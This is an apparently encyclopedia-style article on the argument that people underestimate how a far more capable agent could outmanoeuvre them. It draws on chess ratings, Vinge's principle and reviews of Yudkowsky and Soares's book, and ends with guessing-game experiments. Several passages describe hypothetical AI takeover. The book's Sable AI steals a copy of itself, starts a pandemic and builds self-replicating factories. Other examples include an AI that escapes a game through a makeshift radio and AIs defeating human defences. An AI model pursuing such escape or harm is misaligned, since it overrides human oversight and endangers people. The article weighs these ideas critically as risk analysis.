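# Intelligence gaps: why people underestimate how a much more capable agent could outmanoeuvre them

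## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

The argument from intelligence gaps is part of the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to the argument, people underestimate how thoroughly a much more capable agent could outmanoeuvre them, because almost nobody has been on the losing side of a large gap in general ability. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an outcome, such as a person, a company, an army or a machine. The argument's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that opposes building AI smarter than people.

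The question matters in practice because many plans for living alongside very capable AI assume that people would notice a hostile move in time and could counter it, for example by cutting a machine off from the internet. Anyone who misjudges the intelligence gap will also misjudge whether those plans would work.

Set out as numbered steps, the argument runs:

1. A more capable agent can reach its goals against the opposition of less capable ones.
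2. A weaker agent cannot list the stronger agent's options in advance.
3. People judge a threat by the options they can picture and the opponents they have met.
4. Nobody has faced an opponent far above the human range in general ability.
5. So people's estimates of what such an opponent could do are too low.

### Four terms

*Steering* means choosing actions that bring about a wanted outcome, including against opposition. The term comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, which checkmates its human opponents whatever they try. They define intelligence by the work it does, much as a physicist defines an engine. A rocket motor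 and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another form of energy into motion. On this definition, a machine can steer well without being conscious or thinking as people do.

A *capability gap* is a difference between two agents in how reliably each gets the outcome it aims for, in one domain or in many. The gap between a chess champion and a beginner is large but limited to chess. The argument concerns a large gap across many domains.

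A *resource advantage* is whatever one side has more of besides skill, such as pieces, people, money, weapons or time. Skill can make up for some shortage of resources, so the result alone doesn't show which of the two decided it. Chess players separate them by having the stronger side start with fewer pieces. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes games in which people who began a rook ahead of the engine Leela needed near-perfect play to win.

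A *superintelligence* is a system much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking task. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, defines it more loosely as a mind much more intelligent than any human. Stockfish doesn't meet either definition because it can only play chess.

### What each premise rests on

Premise 1, that the more capable agent can get its way, is close to true by definition when the two sides have equal resources, because capability means how reliably an agent gets the outcome it aims for. How large a resource advantage a given capability gap can overcome is an open question that only evidence can settle.

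The claim that a weaker agent cannot list the stronger one's options (premise 2) is also mostly conceptual. Someone who could write down every good plan a stronger opponent would find, and recognise each as good, could use those plans and would not be the weaker planner. "Options" has to mean whole plans here, because even a novice at chess can list the legal moves in a position. The essay *Just how good are modern chess computers* opens with a novice who reasons that there are only about 20 of them and that half are easy to rule out. But the novice cannot list the long sequences of play that make one of those moves win. Outside a board game, the weaker agent doesn't even have a list of moves. The *Superintelligence FAQ* compares people with lions. It says that people control lions completely, by methods no lion could answer or comprehend, and that a group of lions speculating about human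 powers would have thought nuclear weapons a silly idea. The result can still be predicted, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, people who cannot guess Stockfish's moves can name the winner.

Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, so definitions alone can't establish it. Its most elaborate illustration is a work of fiction, Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master, a professional who beats everyone he plays in the town. Humman loses and attributes it to luck near the end. The master had played mostly defensively and left Humman's many errors unpunished so that he might learn something. Humman admits that his opponent was faster and could play three games at once, because he could see both of those things.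 He cannot imagine that the moves themselves were better, because he noticed no idea in them that was new to him. The story illustrates the mistake clearly but is not evidence of how common it is, and several readers who commented on it found Humman too much of a caricature to persuade anyone who disagreed.

A second account of why people go wrong is that many take skilled humans to be near the top of the possible range of mental ability. This is how one defender of *The Problem*, an essay arguing against building superintelligence, paraphrased its point in an online discussion of the essay. A person could hold this belief without ever trying to picture an opponent's options, so evidence for one account is not automatically evidence for the other.

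The historical claim that nobody has faced an opponent far above the human range in general ability is hard to dispute as worded. People have faced superhuman opponents in narrow fields. Chess players lose to Stockfish, and private investors trade against a stock market that prices most shares better than any of them can. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the deference such opponents earn. When Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad, a sensible amateur checks the board again for what they missed. A few professionals get similar deference within their own profession, but nobody has a reputation for never doing anything stupid in any field.

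Premise 4 may not stay true in its present form for long, however. A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* disputed the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips people almost as soon as it can do a task at all, citing chess, Go, mathematics and programming as counterexamples. If machines spend several years being roughly as good as people, people will get some practice against slightly stronger opponents before they meet far stronger ones. It is uncertain whether this would teach them much about the larger gap, but it would be more practice than they have had so far.

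The conclusion does not strictly follow even if all four premises are true. People who list a more capable agent's options will underestimate it only if they forget that the list is incomplete. An amateur playing a grandmaster expects to lose without being able to say how, and so has already corrected for the missing options. People also err in the other direction, by imagining feats that physics or a lack of information would rule out. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that people typically leave out more than they invent and fail to allow for this. That premise is empirical, and much of the argument's strength depends on it.

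None of the five steps is about what an AI would want, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still expect advanced AI to be friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* that two very good predictors will tend to agree, because there is one reality to predict, but two very good steerers may steer toward entirely different outcomes, as skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do.

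### Putting a number on a gap

Chess has the most familiar measure of a capability gap, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. Each player carries a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected score. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, state the formula that the American federation uses:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

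Here *d* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so an expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10 to that power is 0.316, so the expected score is 1 divided by 1.316, or 0.76.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Ratio of the two expected scores |
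|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 2,449 | 99.99992% | about 1.3 million to 1 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio by ten. The last row compares two real players, the blogger titotal and the chess engine Stockfish 14. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal reports a strength of about 1100, typical of a casual player, and takes Stockfish 14's rating as 3549. The gap of 2,449 points is about 6.12 steps of 400, so the ratio is 10 to the power 6.12, or about 1.3 million.

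The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the rating that a person's claimed chances imply. To have the 40% chance he claims against a master rated 2400, Mr. Humman would need a rating of 2330, which a neighbour could quickly work out on a phone.

The figure of 1 in 1.3 million comes from a formula that does well within the range of ordinary play. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg compared the formula with about 2.1 million games between people rated 2000 or more and found it largely accurate, with an error that grows as the rating gap widens. Human underdogs score better than the formula predicts. For a player rated 2400 with the white pieces against Carlsen, then rated 2872, the formula gives an expected score of about 6%. Berg's correction, which includes the advantage of moving first, raises it to about 15%. But in nearly 100,000 games between chess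 engines, the underdogs did worse than predicted.

A casual player against an engine belongs to neither group, and the gap is several times wider than those that supply most of the data and far beyond the end of the official tables. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its scale as arbitrary and lists the gap for a perfect score as a notional 800 points, because no finite gap corresponds to winning every game. At a difference of 750, according to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, the stronger player's expected score is already exactly 100%. titotal calls estimates like 1 in 1.3 million crude and suspects that the casual player's true chance is lower still, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code. The figure is best read as "practically never".

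### Why one number suits chess better than life

A single rating works in chess because results are mostly transitive, meaning that if Ann usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Carl, Ann usually beats Carl. The Elo formula makes the stronger assumption that these advantages multiply. If Ann's expected score is ten times Ben's when they meet, and Ben's is ten times Carl's, then Ann's should be a hundred times Carl's. People's results didn't have to fit this pattern, and a character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* explains why they do without assuming that a player's skill is a single number in the head. Players differ in thousands of small ways, including how they handle forks and pawn structures and how well they slept, but when two players are clearly unequal, most of the differences favour the same one.

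Skill is also easy to measure in chess, because the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, they begin with equal forces, and they can play again and again. Outside the game, titotal points out, there are secrets, betrayals, new technologies and far more strategies to choose from, and titotal expects all of these to favour the more intelligent side. Starting positions can also be far more lopsided than any chess handicap. No one has a record of thousands of comparable contests from which to calculate a rating of people's ability to get their way in the world, and a person who excels at one part of it may be hopeless at another. Yudkowsky's fictional master concedes that Humman surely knows many things he does not, but in the "smaller universe" of chess one player can be simply better.

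Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this complexity into an objection to the idea of superhuman AI. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking rather than a single dimension, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly also argued from engineering that no design can be the best in every respect at once, so a mind that does everything will perform worse than specialists at their own tasks.

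The first half of this is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because one agent could be ahead on every dimension of intelligence, even if there are many. The computer scientist Ed Felten gave an example from baseball in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them. A reader of the post replied that the component skills of a centre fielder are well known and easy to test, while those of intelligence are not. That is a fair objection and a reason to be modest about measurement. On trade-offs, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written against Kelly's position, argues that the constraints on evolved brains, such as the need for the skull to fit through the birth canal,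 need not bind machines.

The argument from intelligence gaps, though, doesn't require the stronger agent to be ahead of its opponents on every dimension. Only its success at steering events towards its goals matters. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defined intelligence in a 2008 dissertation, quoted in Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that standard the squirrel's memory for acorns counts for little, because people are worse at finding acorns but still decide whether the wood stays standing. Kelly's point still has some force as a warning about evidence, because a wide gap in chess, or in any other single field, is weak evidence of a wide gap in another.

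AI in December 2026 has the uneven profile that both Kelly and Felten described. Chess engines play far better than any human. General-purpose models solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also get simple factual questions wrong, and they are much less reliable at controlling a robot than at writing code. No publicly available system is much better than the best people at nearly everything.

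## Why a stronger player's win can be predicted but its moves cannot

A gap in Elo ratings is enough to forecast the winner of a chess game, but it doesn't help predict the next move. A short proof about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows why.

If a club player could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position, without help from a machine, they could play those moves against Kasparov and be as strong as Deep Blue. Club players are nowhere near that strong, so none of them can predict all its moves this way.

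*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, generalizes the example into a rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. Anyone who writes a program that plays better than they do must therefore give up predicting its exact moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched for a move and that it would try to win, but they could not predict where it would put its pieces.

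*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof works only if accurate prediction means predicting every decision early enough to act on it. A chess fan who has memorised Kasparov's favourite openings can often predict his first few moves but would still lose to him.

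One reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by running its program by hand, and wondered whether the machine was really better at chess or only faster. The reader conceded that this would take far longer than any game allows. Still, the objection shows that the proof holds only if "weaker" means weaker with the time and tools at hand. A person with unlimited time and a copy of the program is not a weaker player in that sense.

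### The story that nobody could write

The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that a computer link makes brilliant, appeared in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, according to Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!*. Vinge then tried something close to a sequel, about the first human with the same kind of boost. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in a 1987 collection and concluded that every writer who imagines a mind greater than their own meets this problem.

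Vinge had by then made it into a claim about history. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 piece in *Omni* as his first in print on the "singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress and existing models of the future stop working. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said that writers of technically careful science fiction had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning the planets of one solar system seemed to belong to minds they could not describe.

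Vinge also distinguished a faster version of a human mind from a mind that is qualitatively better. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog experience, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was only about the faster kind.

Vinge's wall is a stronger claim than the principle, because he expected even the ending to be unknowable. Deep Blue's opponents could not foresee its moves, but they had a good idea of how the game would end. Yampolskiy collects several objections to Vinge's claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected some features of such a future to be predictable, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, and that the values of whoever governed it would shape what the world looked like. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics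 still exclude many possibilities.

Writing a clever character is also easier than dealing with a cleverer opponent in real life. A novelist can spend a week on a reply that the character makes in a second, or write a puzzle backwards from its solution, and no real opponent tests the character's plan.

### A random opponent that is just as hard to guess

A strong player's unpredictability differs from plain ignorance, though the two are easy to confuse. In a thought experiment that shows the difference, an amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to each legal move. With 20 legal moves and no idea which is best, the amateur can assign 5% to each. These forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5% probability are played about 5% of the time.

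Suppose a program called RandomBlue takes Deep Blue's place and picks each move at random, using the probabilities the amateur would assign to Deep Blue's moves. On any single turn, the amateur is exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's move as about Deep Blue's. Yet the amateur should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will soon give away its queen.

The contrast holds even if the amateur guesses more sensibly. Some of Deep Blue's best moves look silly to an amateur, so a careful forecast has to leave a little probability on silly-looking moves. Suppose that in each position the forecast gives a 3% probability to moves that really do lose a piece for nothing. Over 40 moves, the chance that RandomBlue plays at least one of them is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. Deep Blue plays silly-looking moves only when they are good.

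A surprising move should therefore worry an amateur playing Deep Blue but encourage one playing RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it passes over the move the amateur thought best, it has probably found a better one, and the amateur's prospects are worse than they seemed. When RandomBlue plays an odd move, the random draw has probably landed on a bad one.

An amateur playing Deep Blue is unsure which moves it will make but fairly sure of the result, a state called Vingean uncertainty. This is possible only because the amateur cannot calculate where each move leads. Someone who could trace every line of play to its end would have to expect the same result from any two opponents with the same probabilities for every move. The amateur also knows that Deep Blue's choices tend to lead to wins, which is not included in the list of probabilities.

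How much weaker the random copy is than the original depends on who does the guessing. If Kasparov wrote down probabilities for his own moves, a program that picked moves at random according to those probabilities would easily beat most people. A guesser who had solved chess would produce a copy as strong as the original.

An amateur who assigns equal probability to 20 moves is equally surprised by each of them, whether a stronger or a weaker opponent plays it. The amateur therefore has to look at the results to tell which opponent is stronger. This is evidence against a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper. He suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observer's beliefs change on seeing what an agent does, and estimating that surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence.

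Yudkowsky made the same point about results in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences. He could not tell Kasparov's play from a lesser grandmaster's, and would have guessed the same move for both in any position. His belief that Kasparov was better still had content, because it led him to expect Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would have counted against it.

His everyday example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car. To be that sure, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the streets. The friend doesn't need to be smarter than he is, because the friend's knowledge of the streets is enough to make the turns unpredictable to him.

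### Mistakes that an observer cannot predict

A player can win nearly every game and still make errors that the loser notices. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose the term *relative efficiency* for a wider gap than this. An agent is efficient relative to an observer in a given domain if the observer cannot predict any of the agent's mistakes, though the agent may still make some. The idea has separate versions for beliefs and actions.

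The price of a heavily traded share is an example of a belief whose errors an outsider cannot predict. An uncle buys Nintendo at $14.81 because he loved *Super Mario Bros.* and expects the company to do well. But the people who sold to him already knew about the game. If it were news to the market, the first fund to find out would buy shares until the price had risen to match. The price may well be wrong, but the uncle cannot know whether it is too high or too low. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* states that nobody can reliably foresee 10% changes, over a month, in the share prices of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index. There are exceptions, such as the friends Yudkowsky and Soares mention who made good money by anticipating how markets would react to the COVID lockdowns.

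The same standard applies to any estimate. Very advanced aliens could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but a human would have no good reason to expect their estimate to be 10% too low because they forgot how light hydrogen is. The aliens can think of anything a human can. If A is the aliens' estimate and X is the true number, a human's best forecast of the error A − X is therefore zero.

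An agent's actions are efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot think of a better way to reach the agent's goal. Carlsen's chess moves are efficient relative to most amateurs, but Stockfish can find better ones. Winning takes a much smaller gap in skill than efficiency does. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is a clear favourite but will still make some blunders that the opponent correctly recognises.

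The standard is useful for judging stories about clever machines. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, an AI tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it. Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether Ultron had better options, and it produced a long list that included an engineered virus. If an ordinary viewer can see a better plan, an efficient villain would have seen it too. A safety plan fails by the same standard if it works only when the machine overlooks something obvious.

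According to Arbital, agents whose actions are efficient relative to everyone are unknown outside very narrow domains. It explicitly excludes companies, whose share prices often jump when they drop policies that outsiders had known for years to be mistakes. One commenter on the entry objected that discussions of AI risk seldom need the idea, because a system could be dangerous while being better than people at some things and worse at others. The systems of 2026 are uneven in this way. People can predict some of their mistakes, so a defence that relies on those mistakes isn't foolish today, though it may stop working as the systems improve.

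### Options that nobody listed

A related idea is *cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is uncontainable for an observer, in some domain, if the observer cannot list its options in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with a chess program and a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can do so for the room, because the program will not take physical actions such as knocking the pieces over.

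In the strong form, the agent knows facts that the observer lacks, and uses them in plans that the observer would not recognise as good even after seeing them. Arbital gives the example of showing the design of an air conditioner to people of the 11th century. They could understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but they would not see why the air conditioner would work, because they lack the physics that explains it.

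Chess supports only the ordinary form, because the novice knows every rule and can be convinced that a line wins by seeing it played out. Claims that an AI could win by means people would not understand need other support, and Yampolskiy quotes two arguments for them. The first is that some domains are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology, where past discoveries about how to influence people often came as a surprise. The second is an induction from history. People in the 10th century could not have guessed what people in the 20th would be able to do, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the relevant laws. He also quotes arguments against such claims. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident that no amount of cleverness will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. And if faster-than-light travel were possible,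 the absence of visible aliens would be even harder to explain.

An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people. A program can find strange solutions by searching possibilities that are hard for people to think about, even if it is less competent than they are. According to Arbital, most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description, so they are poor evidence of a capability gap.

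### Where the proof stops

In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can play perfectly, so even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. The proof doesn't apply there because no player can be stronger than one who already plays perfectly. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power keeps finding better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich because people can explore it completely. A problem with one excellent answer among equally useless ones isn't rich either, because intelligence doesn't help in deciding where to look.

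A game's rules limit a player's options only if the player cannot act outside the game. Arbital gives the deliberately far-fetched example of a noughts and crosses program that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

Many chess positions offer few options. If a player in check has only one legal move, anyone can predict it. In other positions, one move is clearly better than the rest and most players will find it. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made this a principle of his statistical model of chess in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*. The model estimates the probability of each move from its value compared with the alternatives and from the player's Elo rating. It can then predict how often a player of a given strength should choose the same move as a computer. A match counts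 for much more when several moves are nearly equal than when one is obvious.

So partial prediction is possible, and Yampolskiy says his result does not rule out predictions better than chance. But partial prediction would not help much in imitating a champion. Someone who guessed 90% of a champion's moves correctly would get all 40 moves of a game right about 1.5% of the time. On average four moves would be wrong, and one bad move can lose a game. Partial prediction may be enough for other purposes. A guard who cannot foresee a burglar's plan can still be confident that the burglar will come through a wall, a window or a door.

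Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* challenges another of the proof's assumptions, that the weaker side works unaided. A person facing a chess engine can run a second copy of the engine and play its moves, which gives about an even chance of winning. Similarly, people facing a hostile AI could ask other AIs for advice, so the relevant comparison would be between the best AI and people helped by the second-best. This is a good answer to the proof, but whether it is a good plan depends on how large the gap between the two AIs is and whether the helper is on the side of the people it advises. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the helper would be on their side.

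### Asking how humanity would lose

Critics of the case for AI danger often ask how, concretely, an AI would defeat humanity. The question came up in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Jon Bateman, the host, observed that when humans rose to power, no smarter species was watching them, ready to switch them off. He asked how an AI could rise to power under close scrutiny. Soares had already compared predicting how to fight a superintelligence to people in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army.

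Pressed further, Soares said he can either describe abilities that might win quickly, such as designing new organisms after working out how the genome functions, or point out how carelessly people behave in practice. Ten years earlier, he recalled, people had assured him that nobody would connect an AI to the internet and that only trained gatekeepers would talk to it, but companies then put their AIs online as soon as they could.

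Yudkowsky and Soares also give a general reply based on chess, as does Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. An amateur about to lose to Carlsen cannot say in advance how they will lose, but that is no reason to expect them to win.

As a point about evidence this is correct, within limits. The odds that an AI would win should change as follows when people try to find its winning plan and fail:

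new odds = old odds × (chance of finding no plan if it would win) / (chance of finding no plan if it would not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would find no convincing plan 99% of the time if the AI could not win. If the gap is wide and they would miss a real winning plan 95% of the time, the fraction is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, and a 50% estimate that the AI could win falls only to 49%. If the gap is narrow and they would miss a real plan only 40% of the time, the fraction is 0.40/0.99, or 0.40, and the estimate falls to about 29%. Asking people for a scenario is therefore a reasonable test when the opponent is slightly stronger than they are, but it becomes a poor one when the opponent is vastly stronger.

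The calculation also shows the weakness of the chess reply. When the fraction is close to 1, failure to find a plan leaves the estimate where it was, but that estimate still has to be justified some other way. The reply would work equally well for a demon or a secret brotherhood of geniuses, since nobody could say how such clever opponents would win either. Because it answers the same objection for every imagined power, it cannot be a reason to fear any particular one.

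Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related charge against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that its theory cannot be shown to be wrong because it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of an existing superintelligence. They compare the book's method to theology because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about extremely powerful beings that do not exist. The three write for Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse its work of endangering the world.

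They mainly criticise the book's account of what an AI would want. They illustrate the problem with a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague could be plotting to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. But the criticism also applies to claims about ability. If every AI that people manage to control is described as "not yet smart enough", no amount of successful control counts against the theory.

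Some defenders answer that the charge of being untestable applies to both sides. If two people expect the same events until the last day and disagree only about that day, neither forecast can be tested earlier. That is true, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the frightening forecast. Both sides would do better to say what they expect from the systems built before then.

### The scenario in the book and its reviewers

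Yudkowsky and Soares do describe a defeat. Three chapters of their book tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually builds microscopic factories that reproduce themselves. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, found the story engaging but unconvincing. Sable's developers do almost no real safety testing, intelligence services blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Each obstacle that Sable gets past also suggests a defence, such as tighter security at AI companies and laboratories. Kraus left open whether people would win.

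A detailed story about how an AI would win is easy to criticise because every detail can fail. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11%. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky gave a related warning that being specific can itself bias a forecast. But 11% is only the chance of that particular story. A capable agent would change its plan when a step failed, as a driver takes another street when one is closed, so the chance that some plan works could be much higher. How much higher depends on how many alternatives the agent has, which can't be determined from a single story.

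An agent that is efficient relative to people does at least as well as the best plan they can think of for it. Scenarios therefore have a more limited use, since a plan that survives expert criticism sets a lower limit on what such an agent could do. To set an upper limit, critics can't rely on people's failure to find a plan and need to show that something other than a lack of cleverness would stop the agent.

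Understanding AI's review of the book calls chess a poor model, partly because of the features that make skill easy to measure there, and points out that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments. titotal has made a similar objection using chess handicaps. The Understanding AI review adds that much scientific progress waits on slow experiments, that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to control, and that Fermi and Turing helped to win a war without gaining political power over less brilliant leaders. Evidence could confirm or refute these points. The comparison with the year 1800 is also weaker support than it looks, because a modern army has factories and trained soldiers as well as better ideas, and an AI would have to acquire their equivalent while people were trying to stop it.

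Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to defining intelligence as predicting and steering. It argues that this definition merges understanding with acting, and so builds the conclusion into the premise. The first premise of the argument it criticises is indeed close to true by definition, but that doesn't make any actual machine good at steering. An AI's brilliance at mathematics doesn't show that it can steer events.

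Other reviewers were divided about the book as a whole. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. A sympathetic reader, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, thought the first two parts were the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but was not persuaded of the thesis because the book didn't answer crucial counterarguments. Transformer's *Book Review* wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read.

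### What a record outside games would look like

The forecast that Carlsen will beat an amateur rests on thousands of recorded games and on a goal that everyone knows. This evidence is the best answer to the charge that the chess comparison would justify fear of anything, even demons, since nobody has a record of demons winning. But superintelligence has no record either, so the comparison does not carry over to it directly. Yudkowsky admitted this in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, where he said that if he had seen "the outcome of a hundred planets in roughly our situation" he would be talking about that instead.

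A much more capable AI's goal would also be unknown. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky could predict the end of the game because he knew what Kasparov was aiming for. He and Soares argue in their book that the preferences of a mature AI are practically impossible to predict. Soares's response is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so an AI would compete with people for them whatever else it wanted. If he is wrong, nobody can predict the outcome. The argument from intelligence gaps doesn't depend on Soares being right, because it only concerns what would happen if an AI did work against people.

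Without a record of contests, some readers trust the forecaster instead. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews Yudkowsky's old papers and mailing-list posts and advises against this. His older dramatic predictions about technology had turned out wrong, and the unresolved ones looked overconfident. Defenders reply that people worried about AI also expected general, agent-like systems when most others did not, but neither set of predictions is much evidence about who would win a conflict.

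Useful evidence would come from contests in open-ended settings, with forecasts made in advance and a record of each side's resources. For example, a team could defend a company's computer network against an AI that has permission to attack it. Beforehand, the defenders would list every way in that they could think of. Afterwards, referees would count how many of the successful attacks were on the list. The organisers would then repeat the exercise with more capable AIs, and with less time and computing power for the attacker.

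The chess comparison would have support outside chess if the share of attacks missing from the defenders' lists grew with the capability gap and the attackers kept winning with fewer resources. If the lists were nearly complete, the critics would be right to insist on a concrete account. Either pattern would have to appear in very different settings, such as negotiations and military exercises, before anyone could conclude much from it about general ability.

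## How people reason about opponents and rate themselves against them

Premise 3 of the argument is that people judge a threat by the options they can picture and the opponents they have met. This is a claim about ordinary psychology, so researchers can test parts of it without a superintelligence. Economists have measured how many steps ahead people think about what others will do. Psychologists have measured how accurately people rate their own ability. Some of their most useful studies involve tournament chess players, who lose often and have public skill ratings.

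### A game of guessing what others will guess

In a standard experiment, each member of a group writes down a number from 0 to 100. The prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the group's average, so the right choice depends on what everyone else will choose.

Players who give no thought to the others might write anything, and a crowd of them would average about 50. Someone who expects such a crowd should choose two thirds of 50, or 33.3. Someone who expects the others to have worked that out should go down to 22.2. A player who takes *k* of these steps chooses:

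50 × (2/3)^k

| Steps taken (*k*) | What the player expects others to choose | The player's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 |

When everyone chooses 0, nobody can gain by switching to another number. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. If the game allows fractions, 0 is the only number with this property.

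Economists call the model in the table level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about anyone else. A level-k player takes *k* steps of reasoning and assumes that everyone else takes one fewer. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, a player assumes that the others are a mixture of lower levels. Neither model includes players who think that others may reason more steps ahead than they do.

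The success of these models isn't good evidence for premise 3, because the modellers assumed it in order to give each player a definite belief to act on. A choice of 22 fits a person who can't think past the second step just as well as it fits one who has reasoned all the way to 0 and expects the rest of the room to write 33.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with 67 people in four groups and paid each round's winner 20 German marks, then about $13. In the first round the average choice was 36.7 and the median was 33. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most one in ten people reasoned three or more steps. Nobody chose 0, and one person in ten chose a number above 67, which is higher than the target can be.

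Two steps of reasoning was close to ideal. Two thirds of the average, 36.7, is about 24.5, so a player who chose 22 was near the target. A perfectly logical player who chose 0 would have been further away than someone who chose 33. Players do best by being one step ahead of the others, so a low number is not in itself a sign of a better player.

The groups then played three more rounds, with all the numbers and the average on the blackboard after each. Choices fell quickly, and in one group the median went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. This doesn't seem to be because people learned to think further ahead. Nagel counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and found that two steps remained the most common depth in every round. A simpler rule fitted the later rounds better: people made a deeper cut after guessing too high and a shallower one after guessing too low. About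 73% of the changes followed this pattern.

So the players improved without getting better at imagining how their opponents thought. That kind of improvement is enough when the same opponents play again and behave much as before, but it would help less against an opponent people meet only once.

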